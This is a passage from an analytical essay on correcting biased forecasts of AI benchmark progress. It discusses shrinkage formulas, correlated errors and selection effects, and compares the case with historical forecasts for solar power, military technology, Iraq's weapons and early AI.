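| 4 | None | −3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | Latest error | −0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Average of last four errors | −1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 | None | −6.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| 8 | Latest error | −2.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 8 | Average of last four errors | −3.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | None | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 12 | Latest error | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
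| 12 | Average of last four errors | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Adjusting forecasts by only the latest error removed the most bias but made forecasts three years ahead about 30% worse overall. Adjusting by the average of four errors improved forecasts at all three lengths, though only slightly at three years. An AI forecaster who shifts all her estimates by the size of the latest surprise is using the riskier method, and the risk grows the further ahead she forecasts.

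*Regression* can correct errors that depend on the size of the forecast. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test, which economists have used since 1969, fits a straight line to past results:

outcome = α + β × forecast + chance

Forecasts are unbiased if α is 0 and β is 1, but *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts* (Holden and Peel, 1990) shows that they can be unbiased with other values too. If α is 10 and β is 0.8, for example, forecasts that average 50 have an average error of zero, even though forecasts below 50 are too low on average and those above 50 are too high.

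The economist Henri Theil turned the fitted line into a correction: put the new forecast into the equation and use what comes out. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, sets out the reasoning. Theil split the average squared error into three parts:

(μ_A − μ_F)² + (σ_F − ρσ_A)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_A²

Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the actual results (A) and the forecasts (F), and ρ is the correlation between them. The first part comes from the constant gap between forecasts and results. The second is large when forecasts vary too much or too little with the results. The third is random error, which no straight-line correction can remove. Theil's method removes the first two parts completely on past data, but only approximately on new data.

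Fitting a line to the four benchmark scores from the 2025 survey (forecasts of 62, 60, 40 and 88, and outcomes of 82, 72.6, 40.7 and 80.9) gives α = 19 and β = 0.8. That line would leave a forecast of 95% unchanged and raise a forecast of 10% to 27%. It would also raise the FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right, from 40% to 51%. Four points are far too few to make the line usable.

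Probabilities of yes-or-no events need a different correction, because adding a fixed amount to 2% makes little sense. The usual approach is to work with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

A forecaster estimates *a* and *b* from questions that have resolved. A positive *a* raises every probability, and a *b* above 1 pushes them all away from 50%, which helps if her forecasts have been too close to 50%. With *b* = 1 and the odds multiplied by four, the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 becomes 8.6%, which happens to match the experts' forecast. Before fitting *a*, she has to word every question so that yes means faster progress. Otherwise the same correction will shift some of her forecasts towards slower progress.

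In a discussion of the LessWrong post *The usefulness of forecasts*, one commenter objected to corrections of this kind altogether, arguing that people should fix a bad model instead of putting another model on top. That is good advice for someone who makes her own forecasts, and if she finds the cause of her errors she can usually do better than any average. But the reply was that people often work with someone else's forecasts. A reader of an expert survey can't change how the experts think, so she can only correct the result.

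### Tests on real forecasts

Blanc's review of published tests seems, at first sight, to support correcting forecasts. Elgers and co-authors corrected 6,302 earnings forecasts by stock analysts and significantly reduced the squared error. Shaffer corrected 33 forecasts by a single economic expert and cut the squared error by nearly a quarter. Goodwin corrected sales forecasts at three companies and improved them at two, though the improvement was statistically significant at only one.

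Other tests went badly. Bohara and co-authors corrected four series of economic forecasts, and the errors grew substantially on all four. Those forecasts were averages from a survey of 50 to 60 people, which may already have removed some individual biases, and all four series had strong trends. AI forecasts typically share both features. Moriarty corrected six years of one company's sales forecasts and got a significant improvement in only two of those years.

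In one of the most thorough tests, Croushore took economists' forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP, made every quarter from 1971 to 2023. At each date he estimated the bias over the previous five or ten years and added it to the next forecast. The corrected forecasts had errors 39% larger than the originals with the five-year record and 33% larger with the ten-year record. When he applied only half the correction, they were still about 10% worse. He attributes this to large changes in the bias over the period.

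Some of the damage probably came from data revisions. Croushore estimated the bias in those tests using the latest revised official figures, then scored the forecasts against early releases. When he used early releases for both, the corrected forecasts were only 3% to 5% worse. The correction helped significantly only in predicting the most recently revised figures, which the economists had underestimated by an average of 1.2 percentage points. AI benchmarks carry a similar risk, since the recorded score for OSWorld rose by six points after Epoch AI first published it.

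One remedy is to give recent errors more weight. In Goodwin's *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), 100 people extrapolated series of numbers, some of which changed direction. Theil's original method made some of the forecasts much worse by correcting for biases that no longer applied. The version that gave more weight to recent errors never made the forecasts significantly worse.

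It is less clear whether forecasters should wait for statistical proof of bias before they correct. The simulations in *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) favoured always correcting over correcting only after a significant test, but the simulated data always met the test's assumptions. Always correcting makes sense if the bias is steady, because a test with few observations will often miss a real bias. Ilmakunnas, whom Blanc also reviews, advised correcting only when the evidence is strong or the biases are likely to persist. Croushore's results fit that advice better, because his adjusted forecasts were slightly less bad when he corrected only after a test had found bias.

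Some algebra explains most of these results. Let *B* be the true bias, σ the standard deviation of individual errors and *n* the number of past errors. Without correction, the expected squared error is *B*² + σ². Adding the average past error to the forecast removes *B*² but adds the variance of that average, σ²/*n*. With five past errors and a standard deviation of 15 points, σ²/*n* is 45, so the correction helps only if the true bias is larger than about 6.7 points. The correction is less likely to help if the bias has since shrunk. If the bias used to be 20 points, the full correction helps only if more than about 11 points of it remain.

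The four benchmark scores from the 2025 survey show how correcting for past errors can make AI forecasts worse. Adjusting each forecast by the average error on the other three raises the overall error from 12.3 points to 14.0, and applying half the correction raises it to 12.6. The forecasts were too low on average, but the errors varied so much that the average was a poor guide to any one of them. A test on four questions can't rule out a benefit on a larger and more uniform set.

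### How much of the error to correct

People who doubt the case for raising forecasts often appeal to regression to the mean. Large errors are partly bad luck, which doesn't repeat reliably, so the next error will probably be smaller. This is a reason to apply only part of the measured correction, but it doesn't make an overestimate likely. Someone who thinks an overestimate is due after five underestimates is committing the gambler's fallacy.

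The amount of shrinkage follows from a standard formula. Before looking at her record, the forecaster decides how large a bias she would find plausible, and expresses this as a standard deviation *s* around zero. The correction is then the average past error multiplied by a weight:

weight = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²/*n*)

The weight is close to 1 when she has many similar errors, and close to 0 when she has a few scattered ones.

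Suppose a forecaster's five past forecasts were too low by an average of 20 points. Her errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, and she started out thinking that her bias was probably within 10 points of zero. The weight on her average error is 100 / (100 + 225/5), or about 0.69, so the best correction is about 14 points instead of 20. If her next forecast would have been 40%, she should raise it to 54%. Chance and the remaining uncertainty about her bias still give her a standard deviation of about 16 points, so she should expect the actual score to fall between 38% and 70% about two-thirds of the time.

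The answer depends heavily on how many errors she has and on what she thought beforehand. The table shows the correction, in points, for the same average error of 20:

| Past errors | Plausible bias of 5 points | Plausible bias of 10 points | Plausible bias of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The formula treats the errors as independent, so several errors with a shared cause should count as fewer. Choosing *s* takes judgement, and two reasonable people could differ by a factor of two. Someone who looked into AI forecasts *because* they had recently been very wrong should choose a smaller value, since chance is more likely to have played a large part in a case selected that way.

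Every number in the table is positive because a weight between 0 and 1 can't change the direction of the correction. The five errors in the example would justify a lower forecast only if she had started out expecting to be about 44 points too high. If the correction does change direction, the most likely reason is that she has already adjusted her forecasts. For example, if she raised them by 20 points after the five errors, the remaining bias is about −6, and she should now lower them a little. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that the cause of the old errors has disappeared completely, the correction falls from 14 points to 7.

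### Why points are the wrong unit for percentages

Adding 14 points is sensible for a forecast of 40% or 50%, but it fails near 0% or 100%, as adding 17 points did in the earlier example of three tests. Multiplying the odds avoids this problem. Moving from 50% to 64% multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and the same multiplication turns 5% into 8.6% and 90% into 94%.

The limits of the scale also distort the past errors used to calculate the correction. A forecast that a test score will be 90% can be at most 10 points too low, however much the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress. If she averages errors from high forecasts with errors from the middle of the scale, she will correct her high forecasts too much and her middling ones too little.

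The choice of unit also affects which past errors look important. In percentage points, the 2025 survey's underestimate on OSWorld was almost twice as large as its overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. In odds, the two errors were about the same size. The actual odds of success on OSWorld were 1.77 times the forecast odds, while the forecast odds on SWE-bench Verified were 1.73 times the actual odds.

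## How many independent surprises does the record contain?

The calculation behind the 14-point correction in the earlier example treated five past errors as separate pieces of evidence. AI forecasters seldom have that much independent evidence. Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on five tests, and one new model then sets the record on all of them. If the model is stronger than she expected, she will be too low five times, but she will mostly have learned just that she misjudged that model.

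This can easily happen. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google launched its model Gemini 3 with a table showing it at the top of nineteen benchmarks.

Errors about different models can also share a cause, because companies tend to adopt the same training methods at about the same time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates the latest big change to September 2024, when companies began to release models that spend extra computing power reasoning before they answer. Many of the largest underestimates came around the time of two advances. The misses on MATH, MMLU and school essays came while companies were scaling up language models, and those on the Mathematical Olympiad, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro came after reasoning models appeared. This grouping is rough, and someone else might reasonably count three or four advances.

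Often the forecasters are also the same people, or people who read the same things and so tend to make the same mistakes. One set of participants made all four AI forecasts in the persuasion tournament. Most respondents to the 2025 survey came through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2040.

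Different forecasters may be predicting the same outcome. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compares forecasts of MATH and MMLU from his own contest, Metaculus and the persuasion tournament. A list of underestimates can include all three, even though they are forecasts of the same AI results on the two benchmarks.

### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between AI models' scores on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. So models that do better on a mathematics test also tend to do better on a coding test.

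Other researchers look for a common factor, a single hidden quantity that would account for most of the differences between models:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that one component explained 79% of the variation on twelve benchmarks, whose average correlation was also 0.79.
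- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability score and found that it predicted benchmark results well, although some models specialise.

These figures are probably too high for judging forecasts. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Forecasters already expect this general improvement, and their errors are the part they didn't expect. We should therefore use the correlation that remains after removing that trend.

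Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks by subtracting from each score the value that a straight-line trend gave for the model's release date. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that did unusually well for its date on one test usually did so on the others. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was small enough that the true fall could be zero. Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's study of a different leaderboard, in which adjusting for the models' size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

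The link between benchmark scores may be getting weaker. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 on four benchmarks. Among models released since September 2024 it was 0.43, but he had only four of them. A fall would make sense if companies now specialise more. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller pattern in benchmark scores that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models are good at long computer tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics. If different companies hold the coding and mathematics records, a surprise on one is weaker evidence about the other.

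The 2025 survey suggests that forecast errors are less closely correlated across benchmarks than scores are. Although Epoch AI thinks its five benchmarks may all reflect one underlying capability, the median forecasts for the four with percentage scores ranged from 20 points too low to 7 too high. If errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the worked example, and a correlation of 0.8, the errors one group makes in one year should vary around their own average with a standard deviation of only about 7 points. These four have a standard deviation of 12, which fits a correlation of about 0.35. Four errors are too few to settle the correlation, but it could well be far below 0.8.

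### What correlation does to the correction

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent errors that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of errors and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, which the formula assumes is the same for every pair. The effective sample size is *n* if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Five errors correlated at 0.8 have an effective sample size of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

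In the worked example, replacing 5 with 1.2 in the shrinkage formula cuts the weight on the forecaster's average error of 20 points from 0.69 to 0.35, so her correction falls from about 14 points to about 7.

A long list of missed benchmarks from one year is not much better evidence than a short one. Fifty errors with a correlation *r* of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.24 independent errors, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1/*r*, which is 1.25.

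The same problem affects a simpler test that counts the directions of errors and ignores their size. If a forecaster has no bias and her errors are independent, each forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, and the chance that all five errors go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. That is unlikely enough to make her suspect a bias. But if the errors are perfectly correlated, all five will go the same way even if she has no bias, so their agreement is no evidence of bias.

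Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The table applies both calculations to the same five errors, and its last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve:

| Correlation | Effective number of errors | Correction in points | Chance that an unbiased forecaster's five errors all go the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13.8 | 6% |
| 0.35 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 58% |
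| 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.35 makes a suspicious run of errors look ordinary. The correction shrinks less because it also depends on the size of the errors, and an average miss of 20 points is large.

Overestimates also need to be discounted for shared causes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an Open Philanthropy analysis, found that forecasts of computing power were too high. Prieto traces the biggest of those misses to a jump in the price of graphics processors, which he attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several overestimates may therefore amount to one surprise about chip prices.

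Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The median predictions implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would have been 2.5%. Dillon warns that they probably weren't, since a slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once. With a correlation of just 0.1 between each pair of questions, the 41 would be about as informative as eight independent ones, and a rough calculation puts the chance of such a shortfall at about one in five.

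### Which errors enter the record

A list of past errors is also not a random sample of the forecasts people could have made. Selection can happen when someone writes the questions, when the questions resolve and when people later recall the results.

Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. They have the most room for improvement, and once a test is well known, companies work on it. Some respondents to the 2025 survey noted that people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents allowed for this effort, but their forecasts ended up too high. Forecasters who don't allow for it will be too low on well-known tests, even if they would have been about right on tests that nobody trains for. Judging forecasters by the well-known tests therefore makes them look as if they underestimated AI progress in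 general more than they did.

The 2025 survey also leaned toward one topic. Epoch AI says it helps track one view of the future, in which AI systems automate AI research, and about half of its questions were about benchmarks related to that research. Metaculus forecasters were too low on benchmarks and too high on most other measures, so a survey with many benchmark questions will tend to show more underestimation than a broader one.

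Some questions distort the record the other way. Dillon found cases where a score hadn't improved as much as expected, apparently because nobody had tried. In others, researchers had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. These cases count as overestimates of AI progress but show little about what AI systems could do.

When questions ask when something will happen, the first to resolve tend to be those where it happened sooner than forecast. Dillon had 41 other questions of this kind. Seven had resolved, six of them early, and five of those six resolved before the date by which the crowd gave the event only a 25% chance of happening. This is weaker evidence that the forecasts were too slow than it appears, because it has the same flaw as the tournament's olympiad result.

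To get around this, he went back to all 41 and checked how many the crowd had expected to resolve by then:

| Crowd's chance that the question would have resolved | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The crowd's probabilities imply that about six to eight of the eleven questions in the first three rows should have resolved, but only four had. If anything, this suggests that the forecasts were too fast, although the same data had seemed to show that they were too slow. The numbers are small, and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved, according to comments on it. Anyone can repeat this check on a newer set of date questions, including those from the persuasion tournament, most of which haven't resolved yet.

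People also tend to remember the misses better than the accurate forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports the claim that experts "consistently underestimate" AI progress with a series of examples of surprisingly fast progress, including MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath. It cites the jump in FrontierMath scores when OpenAI announced o3, though the 2025 survey's median forecast for that benchmark was almost exactly right. Steinhardt's first contest covered four benchmarks, but people mostly cite MATH and MMLU, the two on which the forecasters did worst. The forecasters had given the actual results on the other two a reasonable probability.

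Selective memory makes underestimation look more common and more severe than it was. The remedy is to score every question in a set fixed in advance, such as a whole tournament. The 2025 survey and the Metaculus tournament come much closer to this standard than a list of famous surprises does, and both contain overestimates as well as underestimates.

### When a shared cause strengthens the case

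People who favour raising forecasts have a good reply to the argument from correlation. If five errors share a cause that is still present, the next forecast will be wrong in the same way. Suppose someone weighs five parcels on one kitchen scale, and every reading is 200 grams too low. She has learned little about kitchen scales in general but a lot about the one she will use for the next parcel.

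The worked example shows how much this matters. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance of the errors is 225. A correlation of 0.8 means that 180 of it comes from a shared cause and 45 from chance on individual questions. Averaging five errors cuts the individual part to 9 but leaves the shared part alone. The forecaster's prior belief that her bias was probably within 10 points of zero adds a variance of 100, for a total of 289. Her average error of 20 points then divides in proportion:

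- 100/289 of it, or about 6.9 points, is her best estimate of the bias she would have under any conditions.
- 180/289, or about 12.5 points, is her best estimate of the effect of the shared cause.
- 9/289, or about 0.6 points, is leftover chance.

If the shared cause was a one-time shock that has passed, she should correct by 6.9 points. If it still operates at full strength, she should correct by 19.4 points, well above the 13.8 she would have chosen if she had treated the errors as independent. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she should correct by about 13 points. Correlation alone is therefore no reason to make a small correction, because the right size depends on whether the cause persists, and that needs separate evidence. Correlation also means that her next five forecasts will probably all be too low or all be too high, so she should be less sure of them as a group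 than if their errors were independent.

When Prieto published his Metaculus results, a Metaculus employee asked whether the underestimation of benchmark progress was a statistical artefact or a lasting bias, and how likely it was to appear again on a new set of questions. Prieto answered that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. But he didn't think this meant it would continue, because forecasters might have learned from the experience, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its forecasts would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

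The right kind of data here is how the same forecasters do on new questions. In the second round of Steinhardt's contest, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated but superforecasters still underestimated progress, according to Sarma and colleagues. A single shock that everyone had since adjusted to would not explain the superforecasters' second miss. They seem to have kept underestimating progress for at least a year longer than the researchers did. But both rounds took place during the same expansion of language models, so this could still be one surprise spread over two years.

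Data from different periods is therefore more informative than data from extra benchmarks. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each year and none between years, one question in each of five years gives five independent errors, while fifty questions in a single year give the equivalent of about 1.24. Questions on skills that the latest training method didn't improve would also help. If forecasts are too low on those as well, the cause is more likely to be a general habit of forecasting too low than a single technical advance.

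The forecasters' written reasons can also separate a specific mistake from a general habit, sometimes before any new question resolves. Epoch AI guessed at two main causes of the miss on Cybench from the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts in the 2025 survey. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and had only remarked that the test was hard. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test, for fear of scrutiny. That belief about companies was a specific mistake that one year's results could correct. Failing to extend the trend is a habit that could lower forecasts on any benchmark, and a reader can look for it in the reasons people give for their current forecasts.

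## What do other technologies show about correcting one-sided errors?

AI forecasters have only a few years of misses to learn from, and many of those misses share a cause. Other fields have decades of forecasting records, which can show whether a run of errors in one direction continued, faded or reversed.

### Do forecasters usually expect technology too early?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for something like "what were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts passed,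 with an average rating of 2 or better. The judges rated the forecasts of business computing and of satellite broadcasts to homes highly, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. If they meant that as a probability, they were badly overconfident.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kay (1998) writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that extending past progress from 1966 onwards would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics. As with the Metaculus forecasts, applying a single correction to the whole list would have made some forecasts worse.

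*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical knowledge improved accuracy only a little, if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

A low hit rate doesn't show whether forecasters tend to be too early or too late. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Mullins, a co-author, then ran a similar study of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Her team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and determined the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast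 as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. The table leaves out two methods with very few forecasts.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Succeeded | Events that occurred | Average timing of those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | 0.6 years later than forecast |
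| Describing trends in words | 36 | 42% | 25 | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 64 | 0.8 years earlier |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 19 | 6.3 years earlier |

On average, the events that occurred came about one year earlier than forecast, and Mullins concluded that long-term forecasters have no overall bias toward dates that are too early or too late. But her average leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because events that never occurred have no date. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts she analysed had a recorded date. She also excluded a dozen events that missed by more than 23 years, apparently because they came very late, and including them would be enough to cancel the one-year difference.

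Almost all of the forecasts in the last row of the table come from a study that RAND published in 1964. RAND's experts predicted dates that were six years too late for the events that occurred, but much too early for the list as a whole, because two-thirds of the events had no recorded date of occurrence. Dillon's check of the Metaculus date questions showed the same reversal.

(Not all of Mullins's undated events are technologies that failed to arrive. Most of her forecasts concerned population, the economy and other subjects, and where someone had wrongly predicted that a state of affairs would continue, the team did not look for a later date.)

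Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much better record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from books, reports, an article and a novel of the 1990s, and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about technologies that gather or process information averaged 0.87, while those about technologies with physical effects, such as vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about laser weapons, electromagnetic guns and other weapons that fire at visible targets scored only 0.50.

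Their test was lenient, though. A technology counted if any country had a tested system by the deadline, even an experimental one, and it counted in full even if it had arrived 15 years early. A forecaster who was far too cautious about information technology would therefore score very well. Kott and Perconti also point out that they did not count technologies that nobody predicted, all of which are underestimates.

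Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed studies like these for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, many statements were too vague to grade, and there was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. He was also unconvinced by Mullins's comparison with random guesses.

Even so, the evidence broadly suggests that people who predict a particular technology by a certain date have more often been too early than too late, mainly because so many of the things they predicted did not happen. The exception is computing, where forecasts have been more accurate and sometimes too low. The likely reason is that fields like computing produce long series of measurements that a forecaster can extend, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and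 What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an account of a larger study of 1,055 forecasts for the US defence department.

### Solar power and other energy technologies

Solar power is the closest parallel to the AI benchmarks, because forecasters kept underestimating its growth even though the trend was visible. From the mid-2000s until the late 2010s, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* typically showed annual solar installations staying roughly flat. Actual installations kept growing, so each edition's projection started from a higher figure and then levelled off again. The agency told critics, correctly, that the scenario shows where current and announced policies would lead and is not a forecast. But many readers used it as one, and its solar projections stayed too low for more than ten years before the agency raised them sharply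 around 2020. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that traditional models of energy and the economy have also systematically underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated what they would cost.

The agency updated its starting level, but its error was in the growth rate. Suppose installations start at 100 and grow by 30% a year. After five years they reach 371, so a forecaster who expected them to stay level is 271 too low. If she now starts from 371 and adds her old error, she forecasts 642 for five years later. If the 30% growth continues, the outcome is 1,379, so her forecast is less than half of the outcome even after a large correction in the right direction. She would have been right if she had instead raised her growth rate to match the previous five years. An AI forecaster who extends METR's time horizon also has to choose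 between correcting the level and correcting the growth rate, and the expert panel's slow growth rate for the time horizon looks a lot like the agency's.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of two simple trend models. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and under Moore's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each year. The paper started the forecasts at various points in the past and checked them against costs in 2019. The models' central estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the real costs more often. But the models were also too pessimistic about almost every technology.

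Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A model that only extends past trends cannot include such a change before it happens. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the research centre CMCC, co-author Anadon warns that the study covered one period and a set of correlated technologies. Six energy technologies that benefited from the same policies may amount to only one or two independent surprises, as may one new model's scores on five AI benchmarks.

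Social pressure may explain some of the experts' caution. Gambhir, a researcher who spoke to Quartz about the findings, said that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. He also warned that prices could hit a floor. In early 2021 they rose slightly because polysilicon, a raw material for solar panels, had become more expensive.

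Some energy experts lowered their cost forecasts after earlier ones proved too high. Between 2015 and 2020, wind power costs fell much faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. In the follow-up, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts' expected costs for 2050 were about half those of the earlier panel. They attributed the change to the reductions they had already seen and further advances they expected. Nobody can check the 2050 forecasts yet, and the survey team concluded from the two surveys mainly that future costs are very uncertain.

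A forecaster who knows why her method fails can do better than add up old errors. Technologies often spread along an S-curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, shows that standard ways of fitting such a curve put the final level too low, and that this can happen even when 30% of the growth is already in the data. His correction works in four steps:

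1. Estimate the growth rate and the random variation from the real data, since the standard fit gets these about right.
2. Use them to generate many artificial histories whose final level is known.
3. Fit each artificial history in the usual way and see how far the fitted level falls short.
4. Raise the original estimate to make up for that shortfall.

This correction needs no record of past forecasts, so it doesn't depend on whether the last ten years were unusual. But it addresses only the error from the fitting method and would not have helped with a change in policy.

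Wagenvoort also built a forecasting model from 120 historical growth curves. Its median forecast for solar power is about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, which is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today and more than nearly all the scenarios that the UN's climate panel had collected. Its median for wind is about 5, below many of those scenarios. Raising every renewable forecast because past ones were too low would have moved many wind forecasts further from the model's median. The 90% range for solar runs from 13 to 470, so even after a decade of underestimates, the model allows for a result far below its median.

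### Iraq's weapons: an overestimate after an underestimate

Before the Gulf War of 1991, intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but seriously underestimated its progress. UN inspectors later found uranium-enrichment projects that the agencies had missed. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though analysts at the State Department disputed the nuclear part. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

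The first error seems to have been one of several causes of the second. Lord Butler's inquiry for the British government, which reported in 2004, saw signs that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes and so leaned towards worst-case estimates. In the United States, the commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that analysts had assumed Iraq had weapons and had in effect asked for proof that it did not. Both inquiries also gave a lot of weight to other causes, especially bad sources such as a defector code-named Curveball, who made up claims about mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

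The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the inquiries in 2006, thought they made the failure look too easy to avoid. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden programmes before and obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable to infer that he still had weapons. Jervis thought better analysis would mostly have made the agencies less certain and might not have changed their conclusion.

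So the earlier miss was one cause of the overestimate, and probably not the largest. This single case can't show how often corrections overshoot, but it does show one way they can, which the formulas for bias correction leave out. The analysts sensibly raised their estimate after 1991, but they also changed how they read new evidence. When inspectors found nothing, many analysts took it as a sign of good hiding. An AI forecaster can make the same mistake. She might raise her forecast because past ones were too low, then explain away each disappointing result by blaming a bad test or assuming that a company is holding back a better model. If she does, no evidence can bring her forecast down again.

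### AI forecasts before deep learning

AI itself has a long record of forecasts that were too fast. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so progress was about a quarter as fast as they expected (a pace multiplier of 0.25). In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The RAND experts of 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a forecast Muehlhauser cites as too vague to grade. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists, and the market for them collapsed towards the end of the decade.

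Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whether they wrote in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If people keep saying "in about twenty years", the predicted date gets a year later every year. A forecaster who corrected for that record would make her dates later.

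This record has the same weaknesses as the list of recent benchmark surprises. People repeat the most embarrassing quotations, and those from the 1950s and 1960s are mostly overestimates, just as those from the 2020s are mostly underestimates. The old errors also shared a cause, since most of those researchers were working with hand-written rules and logic and expected early successes on small problems to carry over to large ones. That failed for nearly all of them at once. Thirty years of overestimates may therefore include only two or three independent surprises, about as many as the deep-learning years have produced in the other direction.

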